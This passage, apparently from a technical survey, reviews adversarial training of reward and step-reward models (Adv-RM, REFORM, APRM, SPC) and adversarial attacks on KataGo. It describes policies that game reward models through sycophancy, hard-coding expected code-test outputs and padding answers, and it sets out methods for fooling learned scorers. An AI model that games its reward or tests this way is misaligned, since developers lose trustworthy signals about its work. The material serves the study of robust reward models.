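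The −0.70 correlation was measured under favourable conditions. The comparison model was trained on judgements from the same large model that defined true quality, and a model trained on human preferences would make more errors. Bukharin and colleagues also use one symbol for both the plain disagreement and the weighted difference, so it is unclear which they correlated. If they used the weighted difference, the result would mostly show that the comparison model's low scores were accurate. The human judgements of the large reward models are better evidence, and they support the assumption in roughly 80% to 100% of cases.

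### Errors that both models share

Adv-RM trains the attacker to avoid bad answers that both models overrate. In the invented example, the answer that both models scored highly earned −7, even though it would be the most valuable negative of the three if it were terrible. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such answers.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no clever use of the scores can solve this. Write each model's score as the true quality plus an error:

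rⱼ = q + eⱼ

If the true quality rises by any amount h and every model's error falls by h, all the scores stay the same, and so does anything calculated from them, including the disagreement. For example, if two models both give an answer a 2, it may deserve a 2, or it may deserve −1 and both scores are too high by 3. Only outside information about quality can distinguish these cases, and for an agent, an outcome check provides it.

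Shared errors are common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, starting from five separately pretrained language models. When one reward model was used to pick the best of many answers, others built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate that answer too, while those built on a different pretrained model scored it much lower. A comparison model with different pretraining should therefore reveal more of the target's errors. In Adv-RM's synthetic test, the two models shared both their pretraining and their preference data.

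Even reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained against mixed ensembles learned to overuse formulaic answer formats or write overly long summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a policy trained on the combined judgement of several models improved at first but later over-optimised.

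*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests Adv-RM on weaknesses that reward models are likely to share, such as sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, and gaming code tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The paper's own system trains an attacker, the Hacker, without a comparison model. The Hacker earns reward for a high score from the target reward model and for getting past an Auditor, a classifier that reads the target's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is genuinely good. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during policy training.

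They also ran a version that only retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without using the Auditor during policy training. This allows a comparison of the two attackers' data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, and lower numbers are better.

| Policy training | Sycophancy | Gamed code tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 40.6% |
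| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed more than half of the added sycophancy but less than half of the added gaming. Training on the Hacker's answers gave results four to five points better on each measure. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's remaining failures to biases that both of its reward models learned from their training data. That is plausible, though the two attackers also differ in other ways. After retraining on either attacker's answers, the policy still gamed about a third of the code tasks. Keeping a trained detector active throughout policy training helped much more than better negatives did.

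### Attacks without a comparison model

If an attacker can only write bad answers, its answers can be labeled bad without a comparison model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it prefers harmful or unhelpful answers. At each step, their method, REFORM, looks at the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that raises the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent.

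REFORM can also search for good answers that the reward model underrates, an error that hard negatives cannot correct. A policy trained on the correct labels writes good answers, and the search picks tokens that lower their scores. REFORM had its clearest advantage over simpler searches, such as random edits and prompted rewrites, in finding these answers. The simpler searches were already fairly good at finding bad answers that the reward model overrated.

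Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for only 5% of the training pairs, kept those that the reward model ranked wrongly, and retrained it. The new model was on average more robust to added length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, although the search had not targeted any of these. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not fall.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder method to guarantee bad answers. An attacker model writes ordinary text, and a fixed substitution swaps its tokens for others, so the reward model receives gibberish. The attacker is trained only on the reward model's score. In one version, all 800 test answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, although the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random tokens scored far lower, so the attacker had found particular patterns that raise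 the score. These attacks show how large a reward model's errors can be, but they are probably less useful as training data, because an ordinary policy is unlikely to write anything similar.

### Protection against other kinds of attack

A reward model retrained on one attacker's examples may still be vulnerable to other attackers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by training 3-billion-parameter reward models against different attacks and testing each model against all of them.

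Three of the attacks edit a rejected answer until it scores higher than the preferred one. They use random changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or natural-looking swaps proposed by another language model. Each of these attacks can make up to 512 edits and try 256 candidates for every edit. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

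The training needed no new human labels. For the random edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, it penalised the reward model whenever the altered answer scored higher than the original. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after medium-strength training.

| Trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
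| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Protection transferred partly between similar attacks. Training against gradient-guided swaps also reduced the success of random edits by about 20 points but barely affected inserted sentences. Training against inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack but helped only a little against edits. Combining these attacks in training, along with small perturbations of the model's internal representation of the text, gave the broadest protection.

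No version reliably stopped natural swaps, which are probably closest to what a policy would write. The combination made them harder, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83. Stronger training against gradient-guided swaps alone worked better, with natural swaps succeeding 89.7% of the time and random edits only 30.3%. So training on a variety of negatives is not always better than training harder on one kind.

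Success rates also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In a separate test on a search engine's scoring model, training against random edits seemed to reduce their success rate from 72% to 9%. But when Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker a larger budget, it succeeded against the trained model 78% of the time.

The combined training also improved policies modestly. An automated judge preferred answers from a policy trained against the hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and answers from a policy trained against the original in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The small gain is consistent with Adv-RM's small improvement in peak quality.

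Beigi and colleagues found more encouraging transfer with their Auditor, which helped suppress exploits in areas it had not been trained on. But attacks transferred too. A Hacker trained only to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, even though it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody has tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks, so the evidence for their robustness comes mainly from tests against Adv-RM's own attacker. Similarly, training a web agent's reward model on premature purchases might do little to lower its scores for an agent that keeps opening and closing product pages, because the two failures have little in common.

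## Training a generator against the step model: APRM

Unlike Adv-RM, which attacks reward models that score whole answers, APRM attacks a step reward model. A language model rewrites correct reasoning steps so that they become wrong, and the reward model learns to catch the errors. Juneja and colleagues introduced APRM in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a November 2025 preprint later published at ICML 2026. They tested it only on mathematics and science problems, but it is the closest published system to hard-negative training for agents.

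### The payoffs

The attacker, which they call the generator, receives a problem and one step from a known correct solution, the gold step. It rewrites the step, and the reward model judges whether the result is right or wrong. A program called the oracle determines whether the rewritten step really is wrong. The two models then receive these payoffs:

| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator | Reward model |
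|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Right | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

This is a general-sum game, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In the last row, for example, both players lose.

The generator's −1 discourages changes so small that they leave the step correct. Suppose a share w of its rewritten steps are really wrong, and the reward model accepts a share f of those. The generator's average payoff is

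wf − (1 − w)

Crude errors that are always wrong but fool the reward model 10% of the time earn the generator 0.10. Subtler attempted errors earn 0.20 if 80% of them are wrong and half of those fool the reward model. Still subtler attempts earn −0.04 if 60% of them are wrong and 60% of those fool the reward model. The generator therefore does best by making errors that are subtle but still reliably wrong.

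### How the two models train

Juneja and colleagues start both models from Llama 3.1 8B and train them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They update one model for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, then switch. Half of the reward model's examples are gold steps from MATH, a set of competition problems, and half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator.

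The old negatives serve the same purpose as in InversePRM. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related adversarial system that also stores old examples. It updates the reward model several times for each policy update so that the reward model can keep up with the policy, whereas APRM updates its generator and reward model the same number of times.

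Because the right steps come from a dataset and the wrong ones from a Llama model, the reward model could do well just by detecting where a step came from. One test suggests that it learned more than this. On part of PRM800K, where a language model wrote both the right and the wrong steps, APRM matched the human labels more often than any of the reward models Juneja and colleagues compared it with.

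PPO also changes which negatives matter most. Under cross-entropy, a wrong step scored 0.95 produces a gradient 19 times as large as one scored 0.05. In APRM, a reward model that accepts a wrong step with probability p has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The slope of this payoff with respect to the logit is

−2p(1 − p)

The slope is −0.095 at a score of 0.95, −0.5 at 0.5, and −0.095 again at 0.05. The reward model therefore learns most from steps it scores near 0.5, and it learns no more from a bad step it confidently accepts than from one it already rejects. This is because PPO learns from the verdicts the model samples, and a model that gives one verdict 95% probability rarely samples the other. PPO also clips and rescales its updates, so the actual slopes will differ somewhat. Still, APRM loses much of the benefit of hard negatives under cross-entropy, and training on the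 same negatives with cross-entropy might work better.

### The oracle

Juneja and colleagues label the steps with automatic checks because human labels are expensive and a large AI judge would be slow. The oracle compares each rewritten step with the gold step in two stages.

The first stage tests whether the rewritten step is a plausible variant of the gold step. The rewrite must differ from the gold step and be between half and twice its length. A model converts both steps to vectors, and their similarity score must be between 0.5 and 0.9. The edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one step into the other, must be at most 0.35 after scaling to between 0 and 1.

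The second stage looks for an actual error. Where possible, the oracle converts both steps to algebra, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. A result of zero means the steps are equivalent. The oracle also substitutes numbers to see whether the two expressions give the same values. It then looks for inconsistent units, theorems used outside their conditions, and illegal operations such as dividing by zero. Two further checks compare the numbers, operators and variables in the two steps.

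Under the rule printed in the preprint, a step counts as wrong only if all of these checks find a problem. A miscounted die would then pass as correct because it has no units to get wrong. The program presumably uses a looser rule, but the exact rule matters because it determines every negative label in the training data.

The oracle can also make the opposite mistake and label a correct step as wrong because it differs from the gold step. For instance, the step might calculate a different quantity that is just as useful. The limits on edit distance and similarity make this less likely by keeping the rewritten step close to the original, but they also limit how varied the generator's errors can be.

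### One problem, three errors

Juneja and colleagues use a problem about a die to show how the generator's errors changed during training. The die's faces are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

In the gold step, two of the six faces are odd, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3. After 500 training steps, the generator produced a version that lists two odd and four even numbers but gives the count as three of each, an error a reader can catch without looking at the problem.

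After 1,000 training steps, the generator wrote that an odd roll doubles every number on the die. The arithmetic that follows is correct, so the mistake is visible only when the solution is compared with the problem statement.

After 3,000 steps, the generator correctly worked out both versions of the die, with a 2 on two of six faces after an odd roll and on one of six after an even roll. It then took a plain average of 2/6 and 1/6 and got 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely, so the correct answer is

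(1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9

This is a good hard negative because every number except the last is right and students really make this mistake. But it doesn't seem to satisfy the oracle's rules. The gold step has about 210 characters and this one has about 380, so turning one into the other takes at least 170 changes. Edit distance is usually divided by the length of the longer text, which gives at least 44% here, above the 35% limit. Either the program applies the limit differently or the example did not come from the training data.

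### Gains over rollout training

The main experiment uses each reward model to guide four language models, the solvers, through mathematics problems. The strongest trained competitor is ReST-MCTS, whose reward model is essentially trained on rollouts without an attacker. It learns from solutions found by tree search and infers the quality of a step from whether the search later reached the right answer.

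Juneja and colleagues report that APRM improves accuracy over ReST-MCTS by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but a simple average of the preprint's scores across the five benchmarks and four solvers gives a gain of 2.3 points.

Many of the preprint's averages don't match the simple average of their rows, apparently because the preprint weights each benchmark by its number of problems. The scores are consistent with benchmarks of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 problems, and weighting by these sizes reproduces most of the printed averages. The table compares the printed averages with recalculated ones.

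| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, recalculated | APRM, printed | APRM, recalculated | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 1.7 |

The 72.6 is exactly ten points too low, so it is probably a typo. With the weights, the average gain is a modest 2.4 points, but all four solvers improve, each solving 14 to 28 more problems out of about 850.

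The typing error affects one of the preprint's main claims, that rollout-trained reward models stop helping as solvers get stronger while APRM keeps helping. Juneja and colleagues compare ReST-MCTS with tree of thoughts, a prompting method in which the solver evaluates its own partial solutions. They report that the advantage of ReST-MCTS falls from 1.6 points with Gemma-3-12B to −7.6 with Gemma-3-27B. With the corrected average, the advantage instead rises to 2.4. APRM's advantage over ReST-MCTS shows no clear trend with solver size.

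The gain is uneven across benchmarks. APRM leads ReST-MCTS by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and by 3.1 (5.3 in the preprint) on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam. On MATH500, whose problems come from the same collection as the gold steps, APRM is nearly a point worse. The attacker seems to have helped mostly on unfamiliar problems, where a reward model trained on fixed data should be weakest.

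The oracle's labels can catch invalid steps that rollout labels would count as good because they lead to the right answer. For example, one problem asks for the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancelled the common factor x − 1 and got 5, the expected answer, but cancelling isn't valid at x = 1 because it means dividing by zero. ReST-MCTS approved the step and APRM flagged it. Catching such steps may matter less for agents, whose developers often care more about whether the task can still succeed than about whether each action was justified.

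Results on SciBench, a set of university science problems, are harder to interpret. APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with the three larger solvers. With Gemma-3-12B, it beat ReST-MCTS by 1.4 points but scored 4.4 points below tree of thoughts. APRM's scores with this solver are 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS's in all ten subject columns, including one where the scores are only 10.4 and 10.0. The gap would normally vary much more across small, separate tests, so these rows are weak evidence.

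### Fixed and adaptive negatives

Two other baselines used hard negatives, one by training the step reward model on a fixed set of them and the other by adapting Adv-RM to score steps. Both scored below ReST-MCTS. Hard negatives therefore don't always beat ordinary rollouts, and a developer who collects one batch of them could do worse than one who spends the effort on rollouts.

APRM did better than both, which suggests that it helps to keep changing the negatives as the reward model learns. This plausibly explains its advantage over the fixed set, but the comparison with Adv-RM is less informative because the two methods also differ in other ways. The adapted version of Adv-RM used two step reward models that differed only in their random seeds, so it would have missed any errors they shared. It also had no gold step to check its labels against. Giving Adv-RM's attacker the same oracle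 as APRM would show how much of APRM's advantage comes from better labels.

Juneja and colleagues also varied the size of the two players, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. Accuracy was about 3.8 points higher with the 13B model in both roles than with the 8B model in both, and upgrading the generator helped more than upgrading the reward model. They suggest that a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. But Llama 2 is older and generally much weaker at mathematics than Llama 3.1, so the result is surprising and is weak evidence of what a stronger attacker would do.

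### Training a policy on the scores

Guiding a solver puts limited optimization pressure on a reward model. Juneja and colleagues also used APRM's scores to train Gemma-3-12B as a policy with GRPO on MATH problems. Each reward model in the table supplements a reward for a correct final answer.

| Training reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Mean of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
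| None | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 46.4 |
| Correct answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 49.8 |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| With APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 56.9 |

The gain over ReST-MCTS is 4.4 points, nearly twice the gain when the reward models only guide a solver. This is consistent with APRM's scores being harder to exploit, since a policy in training has more opportunity to exploit scoring errors.

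Juneja and colleagues compute a solution's step reward by summing the reward model's probabilities over all its steps. Cheng and colleagues blamed this rule for reward hacking, which makes the rise in accuracy more surprising. The correctness reward probably helped, as did a KL penalty and a training method that changes only a small set of added weights.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that APRM can withstand heavy optimisation. Training a policy on APRM's scores alone, as Tiwari and colleagues did with other step reward models, would test this and would be fairly easy, since it needs no attacker or gold steps.

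### What happens without the stabilisers

APRM uses an entropy bonus and an optimiser designed for games, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), to keep training stable. The entropy bonus rewards each player for spreading its probability over many options, which discourages the generator from repeating one trick. The table shows the results with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver when Juneja and colleagues removed these components. The last row repeats the ReST-MCTS scores from the main experiment.

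| Reward model | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 84.7 |
| APRM without the entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| APRM without OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 78.7 |
| APRM without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 77.9 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 |

APRM beats ReST-MCTS by 3.4 points on these three benchmarks, but it falls below ReST-MCTS if either stabiliser is removed, and 3.4 points below if both are. A developer who builds a generator and trains it with an ordinary optimiser may therefore get a worse reward model than rollouts would have given, despite spending more time on training, about a fifth more in this case. The stabilisers' effects also overlap, since removing both lowers the score by less than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

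### The blind spot on theorems

The reward model often fails to detect that a solver has used a theorem where it doesn't apply. Juneja and colleagues give two examples. In one, the solver proved a true inequality with Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, although the function was concave over only part of the range. In the other, the solver had to determine whether this series converges:

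Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

Here ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The solver applied the alternating series test, which requires the signs to alternate from each term to the next. But in this series, the sign stays the same for three terms, then five, then seven, and so on. The reward model still accepted the step.

The series in the example diverges, contrary to the preprint's note that it converges conditionally. Such errors are evidently hard for people to judge too. The 2k + 1 terms from n = k² to n = k² + 2k all have the same sign, and each is larger than 1/(k + 1) in absolute value. Each group therefore changes the partial sum by at least 1.5, so the partial sums cannot converge.

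Juneja and colleagues think the generator rarely produces errors of this kind, perhaps because the model is too small. The oracle could also be the cause. It is easy to write a program that detects when two expressions differ, but much harder to write one that checks the conditions of an arbitrary theorem. If the oracle misses such an error, it labels the step as correct and the generator receives −1. The generator, whatever its size, would then learn to avoid these errors even if it could produce them, and the reward model would not learn to catch them.

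### An agent has no gold step

The same problem would be worse for an agent, because there is usually no single correct action to compare against. An oracle that treated every action outside a recorded demonstration as wrong would teach the reward model to reject good actions, and the generator would earn a reward for finding them.

A line of algebra rewritten by the generator is the whole result, but if the generator replaces a click, somebody has to execute the new click to find out which page comes next. APRM's generator also rewrites single steps of correct solutions, so its negatives don't cover failures that build up over several actions, each of which looks reasonable.

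*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a similar game for mathematics that can label a rewritten step without checking it against a gold one. A "sneaky generator" turns a correct-looking step into a wrong one, and a critic writes a short analysis and a verdict. To check the label, a solver completes the problem several times from each version of the step. The pair counts only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the rewritten one never does.

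An agent's developer could use this method in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but would need to change the threshold. With the current threshold, the check would discard any mistake from which the agent sometimes recovers, so the method would mostly find irreversible mistakes, such as buying too early.

The check on the label was essential for training the generator. Before adversarial training, 21.5% of the generator's rewritten steps caused the solver to fail. Training normally penalized the generator for rewritten steps that did no harm, and with this penalty the share of harmful steps eventually rose to 33.6%. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the share fell to 12.1%, and the harmful steps fooled the critic less often.

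SPC's second round also shows how easily this kind of contest can go wrong. The first round raised the critic's score on ProcessBench from 70.8% to 76.8%. When Chen and colleagues then trained this new critic on a contest against the new generator, its score fell to 72.0%. The generator had fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, so they suspect that the critic had little to learn from it and overfitted. They did better by matching the new generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on data from both rounds raised its score to 77.7%.

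The first round had also made the critic reject too many right steps. On PRM800K, the share of wrong steps it caught rose from 74.2% to 86.1%, but the share of right steps it accepted fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. After the successful second round, the figures were 76.9% and 74.8%. The most useful opponent was therefore one the critic beat most of the time but not nearly always, and finding it took some trial and error.

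### The convergence proof

Juneja and colleagues give a theoretical argument that APRM's game can converge. They prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and that OGDA approaches this equilibrium quickly. But they do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice, and the argument has a gap even in theory.

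It starts by adding two terms to each player's payoff U:

U − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + c × H(π)

Here π is the player's policy, π₀ is its starting policy and H is the entropy. The coefficients τ and c are both 0.01. With these terms, each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own policy, meaning that it curves downward and has a single peak. Concavity is a standard way to show that a Nash equilibrium exists, because Rosen proved that every game with concave payoffs of this kind has one, as *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) explains.

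The preprint also concludes that the generator can't collapse into repeating one kind of error, because its best policy gives every possible step a probability above zero. That is true but means little in practice. With these coefficients, if two rewritten steps start out equally likely and one has an expected payoff 0.5 higher, the best policy makes that step e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely as the other.

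The convergence theorem needs a stronger condition than concavity. Let z stand for both players' strategies together, and let F(z) contain the gradient of each player's payoff with respect to its own strategy, with the sign reversed. OGDA updates the strategies by

z_{t+1} = z_t − η[2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1})]

where η is the step size. The term in brackets is the current gradient plus the change since the previous step, so each player responds partly to where its opponent is heading. This reduces the tendency of two learners to chase each other in circles.

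The theorem says that the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρᵗ, for some ρ below 1. This is called linear convergence. It requires the gradients to change at a limited rate and the game to be strongly monotone. The standard definition, as in *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games* (2019), requires some μ > 0 such that, for every pair of points z and z′,

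[F(z) − F(z′)] · (z − z′) ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²

This means that if both players follow their gradients from two different starting points, the two paths move closer together. Juneja and colleagues argue that the game is strongly monotone because each player's payoff is strongly concave. That doesn't follow, because a concave game need not be monotone, even though every monotone game is concave.

A game with two numbers shows why. One player chooses x and the other chooses y, with payoffs

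U₁ = −tx²/2 + cxy

U₂ = −ty²/2 + cxy

Here c measures how strongly the players affect each other, and t > 0 plays the role of the regularisation. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number. The reversed gradients are

F = (tx − cy, ty − cx)

For two points that differ by a in x and b in y, the left side of the condition is

t(a² + b²) − 2cab

When c is positive, this expression is smallest relative to a² + b² at a = b, where it equals 2(t − c)a². When c is negative, it is smallest at a = −b. The game is therefore strongly monotone only if t exceeds |c|.

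If t is 0.01 and c is 1, players who start from x = y = 0.1 move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0), because each does better by raising its own number, which gives the other a reason to raise its number too. If both numbers must stay between −1 and 1, the game also has equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the equilibrium at (0, 0) is not unique.

If the second player's payoff contained −cxy instead, the interaction would be zero-sum. The two cross terms would cancel and leave t(a² + b²), so any positive t would be enough. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) shows more generally that strictly concave-convex games, a class related to zero-sum games, satisfy Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium. When the players' interests partly agree, a small amount of regularisation may not be enough.

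APRM's game is closer to the zero-sum case than to the counterexample. Whenever the rewritten step is wrong, the reward model's payoff equals 1 minus twice the generator's, so one payoff rises as the other falls. The payoffs stop being opposed only when the rewritten step is still correct. If the reward model never trained on those correct steps, rescaling one player's payoff would make the cross terms cancel, and weak regularisation might then be enough. The conclusion could therefore hold for an idealised version of APRM, but the proof would have to use these payoffs, not just concavity.

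Even a repaired proof would cover a simpler process than the one Juneja and colleagues ran. It treats each player's strategy as a list of probabilities that the player adjusts directly, whereas training adjusts the weights of a neural network. A payoff that is concave in the probabilities is generally not concave in the weights. For example, a payoff equal to a probability p is linear in p, and therefore concave, but as a function of the logit it is an S-shaped curve whose lower half is convex. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and simultaneous updates, while APRM estimates its gradients from small batches, updates the players in turn and trains the reward model partly on old opponents.

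The reward model could also keep making mistakes at equilibrium. If the generator can write wrong steps that an 8-billion-parameter model can't distinguish from correct ones, the reward model may still accept some of them even when neither player can improve by changing its strategy.

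## Whether the contest ends: Go programs, verifiers and game theory

APRM's proof is about reaching an equilibrium, but that is only one sense in which a contest between an attacker and a reward model could converge. The contest could be said to end when:

- the current attacker stops winning;
- no newly trained attacker wins within a stated budget of compute;
- the two players reach an equilibrium.

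An attacker can stop winning because the reward model has improved or because the attacker is stuck, and only a fresh attacker can help distinguish the two. An equilibrium differs from both cases because some attacks may still succeed there.

Adv-RM showed only that its own attacker stopped winning after two rounds. APRM offers theorems about equilibrium in an idealised game, but it did not train a fresh attacker. AgentPRM's success rate levelled off, UI-Genie ran three rounds of search, and Co-Evolving Agents ran three to five iterations. None of these systems had an attacker aimed at a reward model, so none showed convergence in any of the three senses. The most thorough test with fresh attackers comes from the board game Go.

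### A lost position scored as won

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022. Its neural network, trained on games KataGo plays against itself, has one output that proposes moves and another, the value head, that estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The value head learns from the results of these games, much as AgentPRM's reward model learns from the results of rollouts. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in visits. It plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits per move.

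Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that could make only legal moves against the Go program KataGo. A Go player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring.

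KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. These positions are hard negatives in the strict sense, and KataGo could learn a lot from them, but self-play apparently supplied too few. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. If neither copy of KataGo can capture a ring, their games contain no evidence that rings are in danger. Refreshing a reward model has the same limitation.

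The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after repairing a different weakness. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After they added a rule against early passing, that attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker trained against the repaired program learned to capture rings.

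### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, they first trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off. KataGo played 18% of these games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. They then froze the repaired network and trained the attacker against it, giving KataGo more search as the attacker improved.

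With 256 visits, each repaired network soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. Over nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), about 18 times the 282 that the repairs took.

The final network beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so by that measure the contest was over. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three attackers trained specifically to beat it. One continued from the previous round's attacker. The other two had never played any of the intermediate networks. The Atari attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings, and the stalling attacker started from the finished version. (In Go, "atari" means that a player can capture a stone on the next move.)

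| Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's total training, as a share of the final network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The repairs helped at 4,096 visits, where the two new attackers won only 4% to 5% of games, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the original network. But both won easily at 512 visits, which is still enough for superhuman play. The stalling attacker needed only 211 GPU-days beyond what had gone into the original attacker, less than the attacker needed in any of the nine rounds.

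A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because progress in training attackers is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly once KataGo had 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the contest had ended. But the ninth-round attacker beat the networks from those rounds even at high visit counts, so the earlier attackers' training had probably just stalled.

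The repairs also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the original network beat the final repaired one in 66% of games.

KataGo's developer had meanwhile added positions from known attacks to the program's regular training. When he included positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attackers, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days adapting an older attacker to the updated network. The adapted attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, again by capturing rings.

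### Other defences in games

Changing the network's architecture did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two architectures and reports that a known ring attacker's success rate fell from 70% to 24%, but the experiment did not include an attacker trained against the combined network.

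Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of this idea in a fighting game. Agents trained with population methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat every agent more than half the time, so none was close to equilibrium. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

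Agents with similar results against existing opponents can also differ greatly in robustness. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against a learner trained to exploit them. The experiment had only one training run per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How far a reward model resembles a Go program

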